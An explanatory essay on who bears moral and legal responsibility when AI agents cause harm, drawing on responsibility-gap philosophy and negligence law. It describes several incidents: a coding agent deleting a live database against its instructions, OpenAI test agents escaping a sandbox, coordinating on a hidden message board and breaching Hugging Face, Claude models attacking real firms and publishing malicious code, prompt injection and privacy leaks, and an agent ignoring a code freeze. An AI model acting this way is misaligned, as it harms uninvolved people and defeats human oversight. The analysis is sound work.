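# Assigning responsibility when autonomous AI agents install malicious code, breach privacy or resist shutdown

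## AI agents, the people behind them and the meanings of responsibility

An AI agent is a software system, built on an AI model, that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions without a person approving each step. It may run code, send messages, change files or make payments. Companies use agents to write software, deal with customers and do office work, and AI developers test agents' hacking skills on practice targets. In 2025 and 2026, agents did damage that nobody had ordered by deleting live databases, entering the computer systems of uninvolved companies and publishing malicious software.

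Morality and law have old methods for deciding who is responsible for a harm, but most of them developed when people made the decisions and machines carried them out. Applying these methods to an AI agent first requires understanding how the agent works, which people and companies are involved with it, and what it means to call any of them responsible.

### What separates an agent from an ordinary program

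A payroll script reads the hours, multiplies them by the hourly rate and prints the payslips. If the hours file is missing, the script halts with an error. An agent given the goal of getting the payslips out may instead take steps that nobody wrote down beforehand, such as searching other folders for the file, emailing a colleague or estimating the hours from last month's.

AI systems can be more or less agentic. In *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, a report on a Georgetown University workshop, Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024) call a system more agentic when it pursues more complex goals, works in more open-ended environments, plans and adapts more independently, and acts more directly instead of advising someone who acts. A chatbot that suggests hacking techniques to a person ranks low on the last of these measures, while a system that carries out a whole intrusion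 from a single instruction ranks high on all four.

A language model on its own only produces text. Software around the model, which engineers call scaffolding, turns that text into commands, runs them and feeds the results back to the model as text. The cycle repeats until the agent reaches its goal or gets stuck. Error messages are also fed back to the model, so when a command fails, the agent will often try another approach.

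That persistence can go badly wrong. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave several agents email accounts, file storage and the power to run commands, and had twenty researchers probe them for two weeks. One researcher, who was not the agent's owner, pressed an agent to delete an email about a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails. It looked for alternatives, proposed a reset of the whole account and, once the researcher had approved, wiped its own email setup. The owner lost the use of the agent's mail, and the email itself was still sitting on the provider's server. (Verbs such as "proposed" are shorthand here. Shapira and colleagues use such words for observable behaviour only, with no claim about an inner life.)

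How much harm an agent can do depends partly on what it can reach. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from the Singapore government, distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. Action-space is what the agent's tools and permissions allow it to do, and autonomy is how much it decides for itself. Autonomy ranges from a person approving every action to a person only reviewing the record afterwards. Credentials, meaning passwords or strings of characters called tokens, largely determine the action-space because they show another computer that whoever presents them has permission. IMDA advises deployers to block a forbidden tool outright rather than rely on a written instruction not to use it. This difference matters for responsibility because an instruction works only if the agent follows it.

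Disputes about an agent's conduct often involve a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep the agent's actions from reaching outside systems. OpenAI models under test broke out of one and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a simpler failure, in which the test environment had an open internet connection although the company's Claude models had been told there was none.

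Investigators read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, to find something like a motive, but it can mislead them. In July 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had attacked real companies because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims based only on the model's own statements. Further experiments suggested that the model's reasoning had leaned towards the simulation theory despite considerable evidence against it. Anyone trying to prove what an agent "knew" faces the same difficulty.

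In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them. Shapira and colleagues regard this as a structural feature of today's agents and doubt that anyone can simply fix it, because a language model receives instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text. In one of their tests, an outsider got an agent to store a link to a "constitution" that the outsider could keep editing. The agent then shared the link with a second agent without being asked.

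### One deleted database and the parties around it

In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, made by the American company Anysphere and running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job at PocketOS, a small software company. It was working in a staging environment, a copy of a system used for trying out changes. When it ran into a credential mismatch, it deleted the storage volume that held PocketOS's live database at Railway, the company's hosting firm. PocketOS's chief executive, Jeremy Crane, said the agent acted "entirely on its own initiative", as quoted by ACS, the Australian Computer Society. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reported that the agent had standing instructions against destructive commands. Crane told Live Science that it had found the token it needed in an unrelated file (*'I violated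 every principle I was given'*).

Writing for the host, Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explained that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account, the widest scope available, and that Railway's process for creating tokens had not made it obvious which scope to pick. According to Railway, a deletion made through its programming interface also took effect at once, while one made through its website could be undone for 48 hours. Railway restored the data. The backups, which Crane had also reported gone, had only looked that way on screen.

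Seven kinds of party may have to answer for an agent's act. Five of the roles had someone in them at PocketOS.

| Party | At PocketOS | What it controls | What it can know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, which trains the model or builds the agent | Anthropic (model), Anysphere (agent) | Training, built-in limits, when the agent must ask a person | How the agent behaves in tests, but not where a customer keeps its keys |
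| Evaluation partner, an outside body that builds or runs tests | None | The test environment and its connections | Whether the sandbox is really closed |
| Deployer, which sets the agent running and gives it access | PocketOS | Permissions, credentials, choice of agent | Which systems matter most, but little about the model's inner workings |
| User, who gives the agent its task | Whoever at PocketOS set the job | The wording of the task, and whether to watch | What the agent displays |
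| Host of a tool or platform | Railway | What a valid token can do, delays, backups | That a token is valid, but seldom why the request came |
| Outside attacker | None | Planted text, a false identity | The attacker's own purpose |
| Victim with weak security | PocketOS again | Its own passwords, tokens and backups | Its own weak points, if it looks |

The roles overlap. PocketOS was both deployer and victim, and a developer that tests its own model is also a deployer. In the Anthropic incidents, the evaluation partner was Irregular, and Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which had noticed it. The companies whose systems Claude entered had weak passwords and services that required no password. Weak security doesn't excuse a break-in, but it can still expose the victim to legal claims. The Independent Tribune's *When AI goes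 rogue* pointed out that customers whose data leaked might sue the breached company too.

Knowledge and control are often split between the developer and the deployer. The developer knows most about how the model tends to behave but knew nothing about a token in a file at PocketOS. The deployer could have found the token but had no say in the model's training. Some products also let one instruction launch a team of subordinate agents whose steps the user never sees. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal analysis, argues that if the developer's design hides those steps, the user's failure to intervene cannot be a superseding cause, meaning a later event that relieves an earlier party of liability. A user's own malicious instruction might be a superseding cause. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so even a user who was watching had little chance to step in, and PocketOS had to take any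 precautions beforehand.

### Four things "responsible" can mean

Causal responsibility is the widest sense. Anything that helped cause a harm is causally responsible for it, whether or not it is a person. The causes of the PocketOS deletion included the agent's command, the token in the file, the token's excessive scope, the missing delay at Railway and whatever in the model's training made deletion a likely next step. If any one of these had been different, the database would probably have survived. An inquiry starts with a list like this, but the list includes too many causes to show who should answer for the harm.

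Moral blame also requires a person who knew or should have known better and who could have acted otherwise. By that standard, the grounds for blame in the PocketOS case are fairly weak. Whoever created the token gave it far broader permissions than the job required, but Railway's design made that the easy choice. Railway had long allowed instant deletion, and had built the interface for scripts that people wrote and tested. The token creator's and Railway's mistakes both look like ordinary lapses, and they seem minor compared with the loss of a company's live data.

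*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) tested how people judge the responsibility of an AI, its user and its developer. When a scenario included a developer, participants rated the user as less responsible, but their ratings of the AI stayed largely the same. They judged a developer that had ignored its safety evaluations for profit about as harshly as one that had never run any. Participants gave the AI a leading causal role but still held the developer responsible, which suggests that people do not excuse developers when they blame the AI. The experiments measured intuitions, which can be wrong about who deserves blame.

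A person or company is legally liable if a court can punish them or make them pay damages. Liability overlaps with blame, but the two can differ. An employer may owe damages for an employee's mistake that the employer could not have prevented, while a careless supplier may owe nothing because its contract excludes liability. Liability among PocketOS, Anysphere, Anthropic and Railway would depend on their contracts and on how much care each owed the others. Several of them might be liable together, and each could then try to recover money from the others.

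Accountability here means the duty to explain what happened and put it right. At PocketOS, much of that duty fell to Railway, although it had not sent the command and its interface had worked as designed. Railway restored the data, published an account and extended the 48-hour delay to every deletion. Anthropic explicitly separated repair from fault. It said that many factors had contributed to its incidents, but that it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Such a promise is useful to victims because it doesn't have to wait for a verdict. However, it is not an admission of liability, and it leaves an interested party to explain what happened. Anthropic's explanation of its own model's conduct stood for less than two months.

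Responsibility for the nine-second incident therefore depends on which of the four meanings is used. The agent and several companies caused the loss, PocketOS and Railway bear a little of the blame, liability depends on documents and duties that the public accounts leave unclear, and the host did most of the visible repair.

### The machine as a tool

In the traditional view, a machine is a tool, and whoever operates it is responsible for what it does. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) explains this "instrumental theory" with the example of a car, which is never itself responsible for an accident. If the car works as specified and hits someone, the driver is responsible, but the manufacturer may be responsible instead if the brakes fail because the factory fitted them badly.

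Lawyers also have good reason to start with the people and companies behind an agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that courts will treat an agent as the deployer's instrument and hold the deployer bound by its acts. An AI agent "can owe nothing", so any duty has to rest on a person or company. A deployer that can configure, restrict and shut down the agent probably has the control that legal responsibility requires. IMDA similarly says that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable. In California, a new statute, Assembly Bill 316, bars developers and users of AI from arguing that the technology itself was to blame. The Independent Tribune noted that they may still argue that their conduct did not cause the injury or that others share the responsibility.

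A commentary in Fortune (2026) raised another worry about dropping the tool view. It argued that talk of models "going rogue" and "escaping" suits the companies, because if the public thinks of agents as acting for themselves, it will overlook the responsibility of the people who build them. This is a fair criticism of the language, but it doesn't show that agents behave like ordinary tools.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* argues that the theory fails for autonomous systems because they may have no human operator. An owner might die while the agent keeps running, or hide behind shell companies. That could become a serious problem, but at PocketOS and in Anthropic's tests everyone knew whose agent it was. The problem in those cases was the other half of the theory, the specification. An engineer can check whether a brake met its specification, but an agent told to sort out a staging environment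 has a goal, some instructions and many possible ways to reach that goal. PocketOS can argue that an agent which breaks a standing instruction has malfunctioned, so its makers should answer for the harm. The makers can reply that the agent did what such agents sometimes do, and that the customer left a master key within reach. Both positions are reasonable, and the car example offers no way to choose between them. Some philosophers go further and see a responsibility gap here, a harm for which someone should answer although no person meets the usual conditions for blame.

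The tool view rests on three assumptions, and a different kind of failure challenges each one. The first kind is malicious code, where an agent writes or spreads software that damages other people's computers, as a Claude model did when it uploaded a malicious package to the main public library of Python software. This challenges the assumption that a tool's actions reflect the purpose of whoever uses it, because Anthropic had asked for an attack only on a fictional target.

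In a privacy breach, an agent gives personal information to someone with no right to it. In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, an agent refused an outsider's direct request for a social security number, then disclosed it when the outsider asked for the whole email containing it. A tool is supposed to work only for the person who controls it, but this agent also worked for a stranger who changed the request.

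The remaining failure is defiance of a stop order, in which an agent carries on after someone with authority has told it to stop, or acts to prevent its own shutdown. An early example came in July 2025, when a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live data. Replit's chief executive, quoted in Fortune (2025), called the deletion "unacceptable" and acknowledged the complaints about a "code freeze", an order not to change the software. This kind of failure calls into question the assumption that a person using a tool can always stop using it.

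## Whether an agent's autonomy leaves nobody to blame

Moral blame requires both control and knowledge. A driver who crashes during a first, unforeseeable seizure does not deserve blame, because the driver had no control over the car. A nurse who harms a patient by injecting the wrong drug from a vial mislabelled at the factory does not deserve blame either, because the nurse did not know what the vial contained.

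The people around an AI agent may have a similar excuse. They did not choose the harmful action, and often they could not have predicted it. The idea that this leaves a responsibility gap goes back to 2004, when Matthias applied the two conditions to machines that learn in *The responsibility gap*.

### Matthias's argument from learning machines

Matthias explained the tool view's division of responsibility between operator and manufacturer in terms of control. An operating manual sets out what a machine will do, and so passes control from its maker to its operator. Learning machines, on this account, break the arrangement. With one premise added, the argument runs as follows:

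1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if that person had enough control over what happened and enough knowledge to foresee it.
2. The maker of a learning machine cannot fully predict or control what it does once it is in use.
3. The operator cannot do so either.
4. The machine itself is not the kind of thing that can deserve blame.
5. So when a learning machine does harm, there may be nobody who deserves blame.

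One of Matthias's examples is an office lift that learns traffic patterns and leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the business. The manufacturer supplied a sound learning method, but the lift has since changed its own settings. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so the maker can't remove them all in advance. Operators can't prevent them all either when the machine works too fast for them or has more information than they do. Matthias also thought society would not give up such machines, because simpler programs cannot do the same jobs.

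The added premise is that a machine cannot deserve blame. Matthias was concerned only with human responsibility and never argued for this premise. Danaher defended it in 2016 in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*.

### What people could have known and controlled

Matthias was writing about machines that keep learning while they work. The models behind today's agents generally stay fixed between releases, so a developer can test the same model its customers will run. Testing will still miss some behaviour, because the tasks, files and error messages an agent encounters vary enormously. But a developer can learn far more about an agent's tendencies than the lift manufacturer could learn about the lift.

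The argument also relies on a very exact standard of foresight. Matthias rejected the reply that makers can predict learning machines statistically, because a good average does not guarantee that a particular lift won't go wrong. But people often deserve blame for harms they could foresee only in outline. Someone who fires a gun into the air over a crowded square doesn't know whether the bullet will hit anyone, let alone whom. Nobody at PocketOS could have predicted that the agent would delete that volume on that day. But the agent had standing instructions against destructive commands, so someone had thought of the danger, and Replit's agent had deleted a customer's live data nine months earlier.

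In the Anthropic tests, much of the missing knowledge had nothing to do with machine learning. A person could have checked for the open internet connection without understanding the model. The model's leaning towards the simulation theory was harder to foresee, so Matthias's premise fits it much better.

Control divides in a similar way. Nobody at PocketOS chose the command or could have stopped it within nine seconds, but people had decided what the token could do, where to keep it and how quickly a deletion took effect. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) reviews several attempts to base responsibility on this kind of indirect control. Schaerer and colleagues use trained animals as their model. A dog's owner decides whether it wears a lead, though not whom it bites. Sven Nyholm compares people who direct machines with supervisors of other people,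 who can be responsible for acts they did not control at the time.

These replies shrink the gap but do not close it, because even a carefully tested agent with narrow permissions may do something of a kind that nobody had seen before.

### Blame for the decision to release

A company that cannot predict what its agent will do has still chosen to release it, and may deserve blame for that choice. Matthias partly conceded this in a footnote, writing that the lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling unpredictable lifts without a proper warning, although there might have been no safe alternative to sell. That last point is weak for AI agents, because a deployer can usually give an agent less access, or make it wait for approval, and still get a good deal of work out of it.

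Danaher gave two answers to the suggestion that it is always reckless to create a highly autonomous machine that could do harm. The first is that society doesn't treat the makers of other useful devices as reckless whenever somebody misuses them. The second is that it would be unfair to blame designers for behaviour they couldn't reasonably have expected.

The comparison with misuse does not fit these cases well. When someone stabs a neighbour with a kitchen knife, we blame the attacker rather than the knife-maker. At PocketOS nobody misused anything, because the agent was doing a routine job. The argument about fairness is stronger, but it applies only to people who were really surprised, and each published incident makes it harder to claim surprise.

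Danaher's most durable objection is that blame for releasing an agent may not match the size of the harm it causes. Suppose two companies release equally risky agents with equal care, and only one of the agents destroys a database. The companies took the same risk, so it is hard to say that one deserves far more blame than the other. When a large team of engineers is responsible for the release, each engineer also bears only part of that blame.

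Some risks may also be acceptable. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) discusses an argument by Simpson and Müller that starts from the fact that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone involved took reasonable precautions. Society accepts this, and on their view it can accept the same from AI if makers keep the failure rate as low as is technically feasible and minimise both the risk to each person and the total risk. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this comes close to begging the question, because engineers largely agree on what counts as reasonable care in building a bridge, while people still disagree about what counts as reasonable care in AI. The reply is fair, but standards of care can develop, so it also counts against the gap being permanent.

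### Four gaps, or none

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the term "culpability gap" for the problem discussed so far, a shortage of people to blame. They distinguish it from three other problems that may remain even after someone has found a culprit.

In a moral accountability gap, people can no longer explain to one another why something happened. One example is a doctor who relies on an AI diagnosis and cannot give the patient the reasons for it. Anthropic was in a similar position when it had to withdraw its first explanation of Claude's attacks. A public accountability gap arises when a public body owes the explanation and cannot give it. Some US states used private contractors' software to allocate welfare benefits, and when it failed, the contractors could not or would not disclose why.

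The active responsibility gap concerns what people do before harm occurs. Engineers, managers and users may not realise that preventing harm is part of their job, or they may know this but lack the skill or motivation to do it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a technology manager who sincerely believes that a product benefits the public and that its side effects are someone else's concern.

Distinguishing these problems is useful because a remedy for one may do nothing for the others. An insurance fund could pay PocketOS for a lost database without anyone explaining the deletion or changing how they issue tokens. The distinction also moves attention away from learning machines themselves, since large bureaucracies produced most of these problems long before AI.

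Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), denies that the technology creates a responsibility gap. As Danaher reconstructs the argument, no gap arises whether or not responsibility traces back to a person. If it does, that person is responsible. If it doesn't, and the machine is not a fitting target either, then the demand for a culprit was mistaken. Tigard adds that holding someone responsible is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology.

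Tigard's argument is hard to fault as an argument about culpability. An earthquake leaves no gap in blame, however much damage it does. But the argument does not resolve the other three problems. Customers who lose their data are owed an explanation whether or not anyone deserves blame, and engineers can neglect their duties even if no disaster follows. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace much of the disagreement to an older dispute about reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude. Someone who thinks resentment helps determine who is responsible will take a victim's unsatisfied anger more seriously than Tigard does.

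### The wish to punish, and the case for tolerating some gaps

Even if nobody deserves punishment, people will probably look for someone to punish. Danaher calls this mismatch a retribution gap. He cites experiments showing that people punish those who break a group's norms, even when doing so leaves them worse off, and that they fit the punishment to what the wrongdoer deserves. As robots and other autonomous machines cause more harm, more victims will want retribution. But Danaher holds that people deserve retribution only if they intended the harm or were reckless or grossly negligent about it. A company might therefore owe damages for ordinary carelessness without deserving the punishment its victims want.

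Danaher thinks gaps in compensation are easier to fill, because the law can use insurance funds or liability without fault. But neither method identifies a guilty person. Thomas Hellström proposes treating senior managers like military commanders, who answer for their troops' misdeeds. If everyone knew the rule in advance, managers would have a reason to be cautious and less reason to complain afterwards. That might work, but it would still punish some managers for acts they neither ordered nor expected.

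As Danaher concedes, a retributivist strictly speaking need not worry, because nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. The danger is that people will punish a scapegoat instead.

Six years later Danaher argued that some responsibility gaps are worth having. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which moral duties conflict and every option involves some wrong, as when a doctor has one ventilator and two patients who need it. People who make such choices may suffer badly, and others may blame them whatever they decide. A machine could make the choice without suffering, but delegating it relieves people only if they don't then hold whoever delegated it responsible.

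Ezio Di Nucci objects that delegating a decision does not remove responsibility for it. On his view, if a hospital's managers would have been responsible for allocating money badly themselves, they are still responsible when they hand the decision to a machine. Danaher answers that delegating can be blameless even when the resulting choice is not, as when people appoint an arbitrator. He adds that people often deserve little blame for tragic choices in the first place.

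This defence hardly applies to the agents that deleted databases or entered other companies' systems, whatever merits it has in a hospital. PocketOS faced no painful conflict of duties over whether to destroy its own data. Danaher also limits the argument to systems reliable enough to give people confidence, and he accepts that companies might abuse it. Rubel and colleagues call this abuse agency laundering, in which an organisation hands a decision to a machine and then uses the machine to obscure its own part in the outcome. Their example is Facebook, which pointed to the complexity of its algorithms after they had helped advertisers to target antisemitic groups.

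### Blame that gets lost or lands on the wrong person

Sometimes people deserve blame, but the organisation around them makes it hard to see who they are. Helen Nissenbaum described this "problem of many hands" in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which she wrote with Cooper, Laufer and others, restates it for machine learning. The paper treats blame as a combination of causation and fault. When many people contribute to a system, it is difficult to establish who caused what.

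Nissenbaum identified three other barriers. Developers can dismiss faults as inevitable "bugs", people can blame the computer as though it were a moral actor, and software companies can use their terms of service to own a product without accepting responsibility for it. All three have close parallels in the agent cases. For example, people who say that models sometimes do this sort of thing are treating a failure as inevitable when somebody may have been at fault.

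Santoni de Sio and Mecacci regard "many hands", the involvement of many people in one outcome, as a source of culpability gaps. Sometimes they are right. If fifty people each make a tiny, excusable mistake, there may be no serious wrong for anyone to answer for. More often, though, someone is to blame but is hard to identify. Better records could then show, for example, that a particular manager had ignored a warning, though they would not help where nobody was culpable.

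Blame can also fall on the human operator closest to a failure, even if that person had little control over the technology. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed the accident mainly on human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, and managers had ignored filters that kept clogging. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but she criticizes the coverage for not going beyond them. She raises the same worry about the Uber self-driving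 car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, after which the safety driver faced a possible manslaughter charge.

With AI agents, the person most likely to end up in this position is the user who approves the agent's actions. Someone who has clicked "allow" on two hundred harmless commands may well allow a harmful one, especially if the screen shows little about what the command will do. In the record, the approval will look like control, but whether it was depends on how much the user could see, how long they had and whether they could realistically have refused.

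### How people divide blame in experiments

Experiments help to explain why people misplace blame. Danaher reports a 2006 study by Kim and Hinds, in which people held a delivery robot more responsible the more autonomy it had, and less responsible when it explained what it was doing. An earlier study by Hinds and colleagues found that people assigned less responsibility to robots that looked less human. Neither a robot's appearance nor its explanations should matter if responsibility depends on what it was capable of and what it did.

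If people react outside the laboratory as they did in the 2026 experiments with an AI, a user and a developer, a user may seem more or less guilty depending on whether anyone mentions the developer. Such studies measure only intuitions, and they leave out the difficulty of establishing the facts. Experimenters can tell participants that a developer ignored its safety evaluations, but in a real case that is often in dispute.

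### Whether the agent itself could deserve blame

To deserve blame, an agent would need to understand reasons, including moral ones, for acting differently, and be able to act on them. If blame is also meant to lead to punishment, a sanction would also have to be able to affect the agent.

Danaher doubted that robots could meet the standard. Some philosophers deny that a programmed system can have real beliefs or intentions. Danaher also argued that AI works best when it does not copy human thinking, citing chess computers and facial recognition. This second argument is weaker now that language-model agents discuss rules, plans and other people's interests in ordinary language. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had violated its principles. Such a confession is still poor evidence of understanding, for the same reason that Anthropic could not rely on Claude's account of its own motives. A model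 can produce the right words about a rule after breaking it, and may break the rule again in the next session.

Sanctioning the agent itself is also difficult, because a fine would cost it nothing unless it had money of its own and some stake in keeping it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* argues that sanctions could be useful even if we don't know whether an AI is conscious. A court can seize a ship when its owner is out of reach, and on this view it might likewise seize an ownerless agent's funds or halt its software. But *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) points out that wherever the law has ruled on the matter, AI systems are objects without legal personality. It adds that seizing a ship doesn't make the ship guilty and only gives the court power over property in which people have an interest.

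There is still a moral case for holding the agent responsible too. Tigard thinks some kinds of responsibility may suit some machines, and Christian List compares certain AI systems to companies, which many people blame as groups. Blaming the agent might also give victims some relief, but the comparison with companies suggests the relief would be small. Danaher notes that after the 2008 financial crisis, the public was not content with fines on the banks and wanted individual bankers punished.

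Blaming the agent could also do harm now. Danaher warns that manufacturers would have an incentive to design machines that attract blame, because the blame might otherwise fall on them. Developers can retrain an agent and deployers can restrict it, and these are the changes a victim would most want an apology to bring. The agent cannot be relied on to make either change itself, so victims have to demand them from developers and deployers.

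## Careless testing and deployment: negligence and public nuisance

A victim can sue for negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Negligence is often easier to prove than moral blame. A court compares the defendant's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done in the same position, so a company can be negligent even if it never noticed the danger. The court also does not need to know what the agent "wanted", because the claim concerns the people who built it, tested it or gave it access.

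The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a good example to test this on because OpenAI has published an account, with dates, of what its staff saw and decided.

### What a claimant has to prove

A negligence claim has four elements: duty, breach, causation and harm.

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take care towards the claimant. In California, people are generally liable for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care. Courts make exceptions based on factors such as how foreseeable the harm was and how heavy a burden the duty would be. A company attacked by somebody else's escaped agent has a fair chance of establishing a duty, even though it had no part in the test. Courts seldom require people to protect strangers from someone else's wrongdoing, so the developer might argue that the agent was a third party, like a burglar. California's bar on blaming an AI's autonomy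 makes that argument difficult there.

Breach is the failure to take reasonable care, and most disputes about agents will probably be over whether it occurred. For causation, the claimant must show that the harm would not have happened without the breach and was of a foreseeable kind. For example, the owner of a faulty smoke alarm isn't liable for a fire that would have destroyed the house even if the alarm had worked.

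The harm must also be a kind that courts compensate. Injuries and property damage qualify easily, but financial loss alone often doesn't.

### Weighing a precaution against the risk

The best-known test for breach comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, which a federal appeals court in New York decided in 1947. Three years earlier, a tug's crew had adjusted some mooring lines in New York harbour, and a barge called the Anna C broke loose, struck a tanker and sank with a cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. Anyone aboard could have called for help, and nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner lacks care when the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of the loss (P) multiplied by its size (L):

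B < P × L

The barge's owner had to bear part of the loss because keeping an attendant aboard during working hours was a small burden compared with the danger in a crowded wartime harbour.

For example, suppose monitoring a test costs $200,000, and without monitoring the agent has a 2% chance of causing a $20 million loss. The expected loss is 0.02 × $20 million, or $400,000. That is twice the cost of monitoring, so a developer that skips it is careless.

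This calculation assumes that monitoring removes the whole risk. If monitoring only cuts the chance of the loss from 2% to 1.2%, it reduces the expected loss by 0.008 × $20 million, or $160,000. That is less than the $200,000 monitoring costs, so the developer can reasonably do without it. Evidence about how well a precaution works therefore matters as much as evidence about the danger. Warnings also matter because they can change the estimated risk. A developer whose agents have never left their sandbox might put the risk at 0.5%, an expected loss of $100,000. If an agent then gets out, the developer might raise its estimate to 5%, an expected loss of $1 million, which is five times the cost of monitoring.

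L includes losses to everyone the defendant had a duty to protect. A developer that counts only its own losses will spend too little, because most of the $20 million may fall on companies it has never dealt with.

The same reasoning applies to deployment. A narrower token would have taken PocketOS very little effort, and extending the 48-hour delay to every deletion can't have been very expensive for Railway, so even a small chance of losing the live database justified both precautions.

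Juries seldom do this calculation. They usually decide by asking what a "reasonable person" would have done, and nobody can measure the chance of an unprecedented accident to within a percentage point. The formula still helps identify what the two sides disagree about.

### Five decisions before the discovery

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident appeared on August 26, 2026, as did *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR, which tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices, took no payment and concentrated on July 7 to 13. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account. OpenAI's handling of the earlier warnings was outside the scope of their investigation, so the detailed evidence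 on the decisions that matter most for negligence comes from OpenAI, the potential defendant.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. For this test, it switched off the filters its products use to block dangerous hacking, because they would have hidden what the models could do. One of the two models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which did most of the damage, was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release.

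Switching off the filters was not careless in itself, because a developer has to know what a model can do before choosing safeguards for it, and that benefit must be weighed against the risk. But removing one safeguard makes the others more important. OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. Adding instructions takes almost no effort, although they might also have made the test a worse measure of ability. A court would want to see the prompt OpenAI gave the agents, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had not published it.

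The choice of tasks can also be criticized. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and its creators had suggested that some tasks might be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another while looking for ways to cheat. Leaving them out would have reduced the risk, but it would also have removed the hardest part of the benchmark.

During training runs in May, agents began leaving notes for one another on an internal server that supplied them with software. By May 26, some had used a flaw in that server to reach the internet. Around then, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using this improvised message board, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not describe any response.

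The obvious precaution was to tell the security staff, which would have taken perhaps an hour. Failing to do so is hard to justify under Hand's test once agents had reached the internet. Causation is less clear, because the staff might not have acted on the warning.

On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the software server. On June 27, a monitoring tool detected suspicious scanning of the internal network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and recognised that agents were using the server both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. The run continued until the server failed under the load late on July 4.

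This looks like the weakest decision of all. The monitoring had worked and OpenAI had already paid for it, so the only remaining burden was the cost of a pause. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a two-day pause costs $100,000 and cuts the risk of a $20 million loss from 5% to 3%. It saves $400,000 in expected losses, four times what it costs. OpenAI's best defence is that a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so the scanning may have looked like an expected part of the exercise. That defence is weakened because the responders also saw that the agents were using the server to move through the network.

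When another alert came on July 5, responders found that someone or something had gained full control of the server. They took it offline that day, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw. On July 6 they reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the server software. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on July 7.

A jury might find these precautions adequate, but they closed the security gap the agents had used without addressing the agents' habit of looking for such gaps. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. But responders had identified the board on June 27. Courts generally treat what employees learn in doing their jobs as the company's knowledge, so the leaders' ignorance would probably count against OpenAI.

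**Leaving the agents' reasoning unmonitored.** Minutes into July 8, agents reached the internet again. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in ExploitGym experiments that began that day. From July 10, some of them collected login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. Between July 11 and 13, they ran code on 41 of the machines behind Hugging Face's dataset service and downloaded four private collections of its source code.

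OpenAI already had software that read the chains of thought of its internal coding agents, but it had focused much less on research tests like this one. It now says that its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. For a claimant this is close to ideal evidence of causation, and since the method already existed, extending it should have been affordable. But OpenAI designed the current version knowing what had happened, and a monitor built in June might have missed the same activity. California also generally bars claimants from using later safety improvements to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise be afraid to make them. An expert witness might therefore have to show independently that monitoring would have given a warning in time.

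### The discovery, and where the accounts differ

On July 16 Hugging Face announced a break-in. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19 agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems and set off an alarm. OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on July 20, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public about it on July 21.

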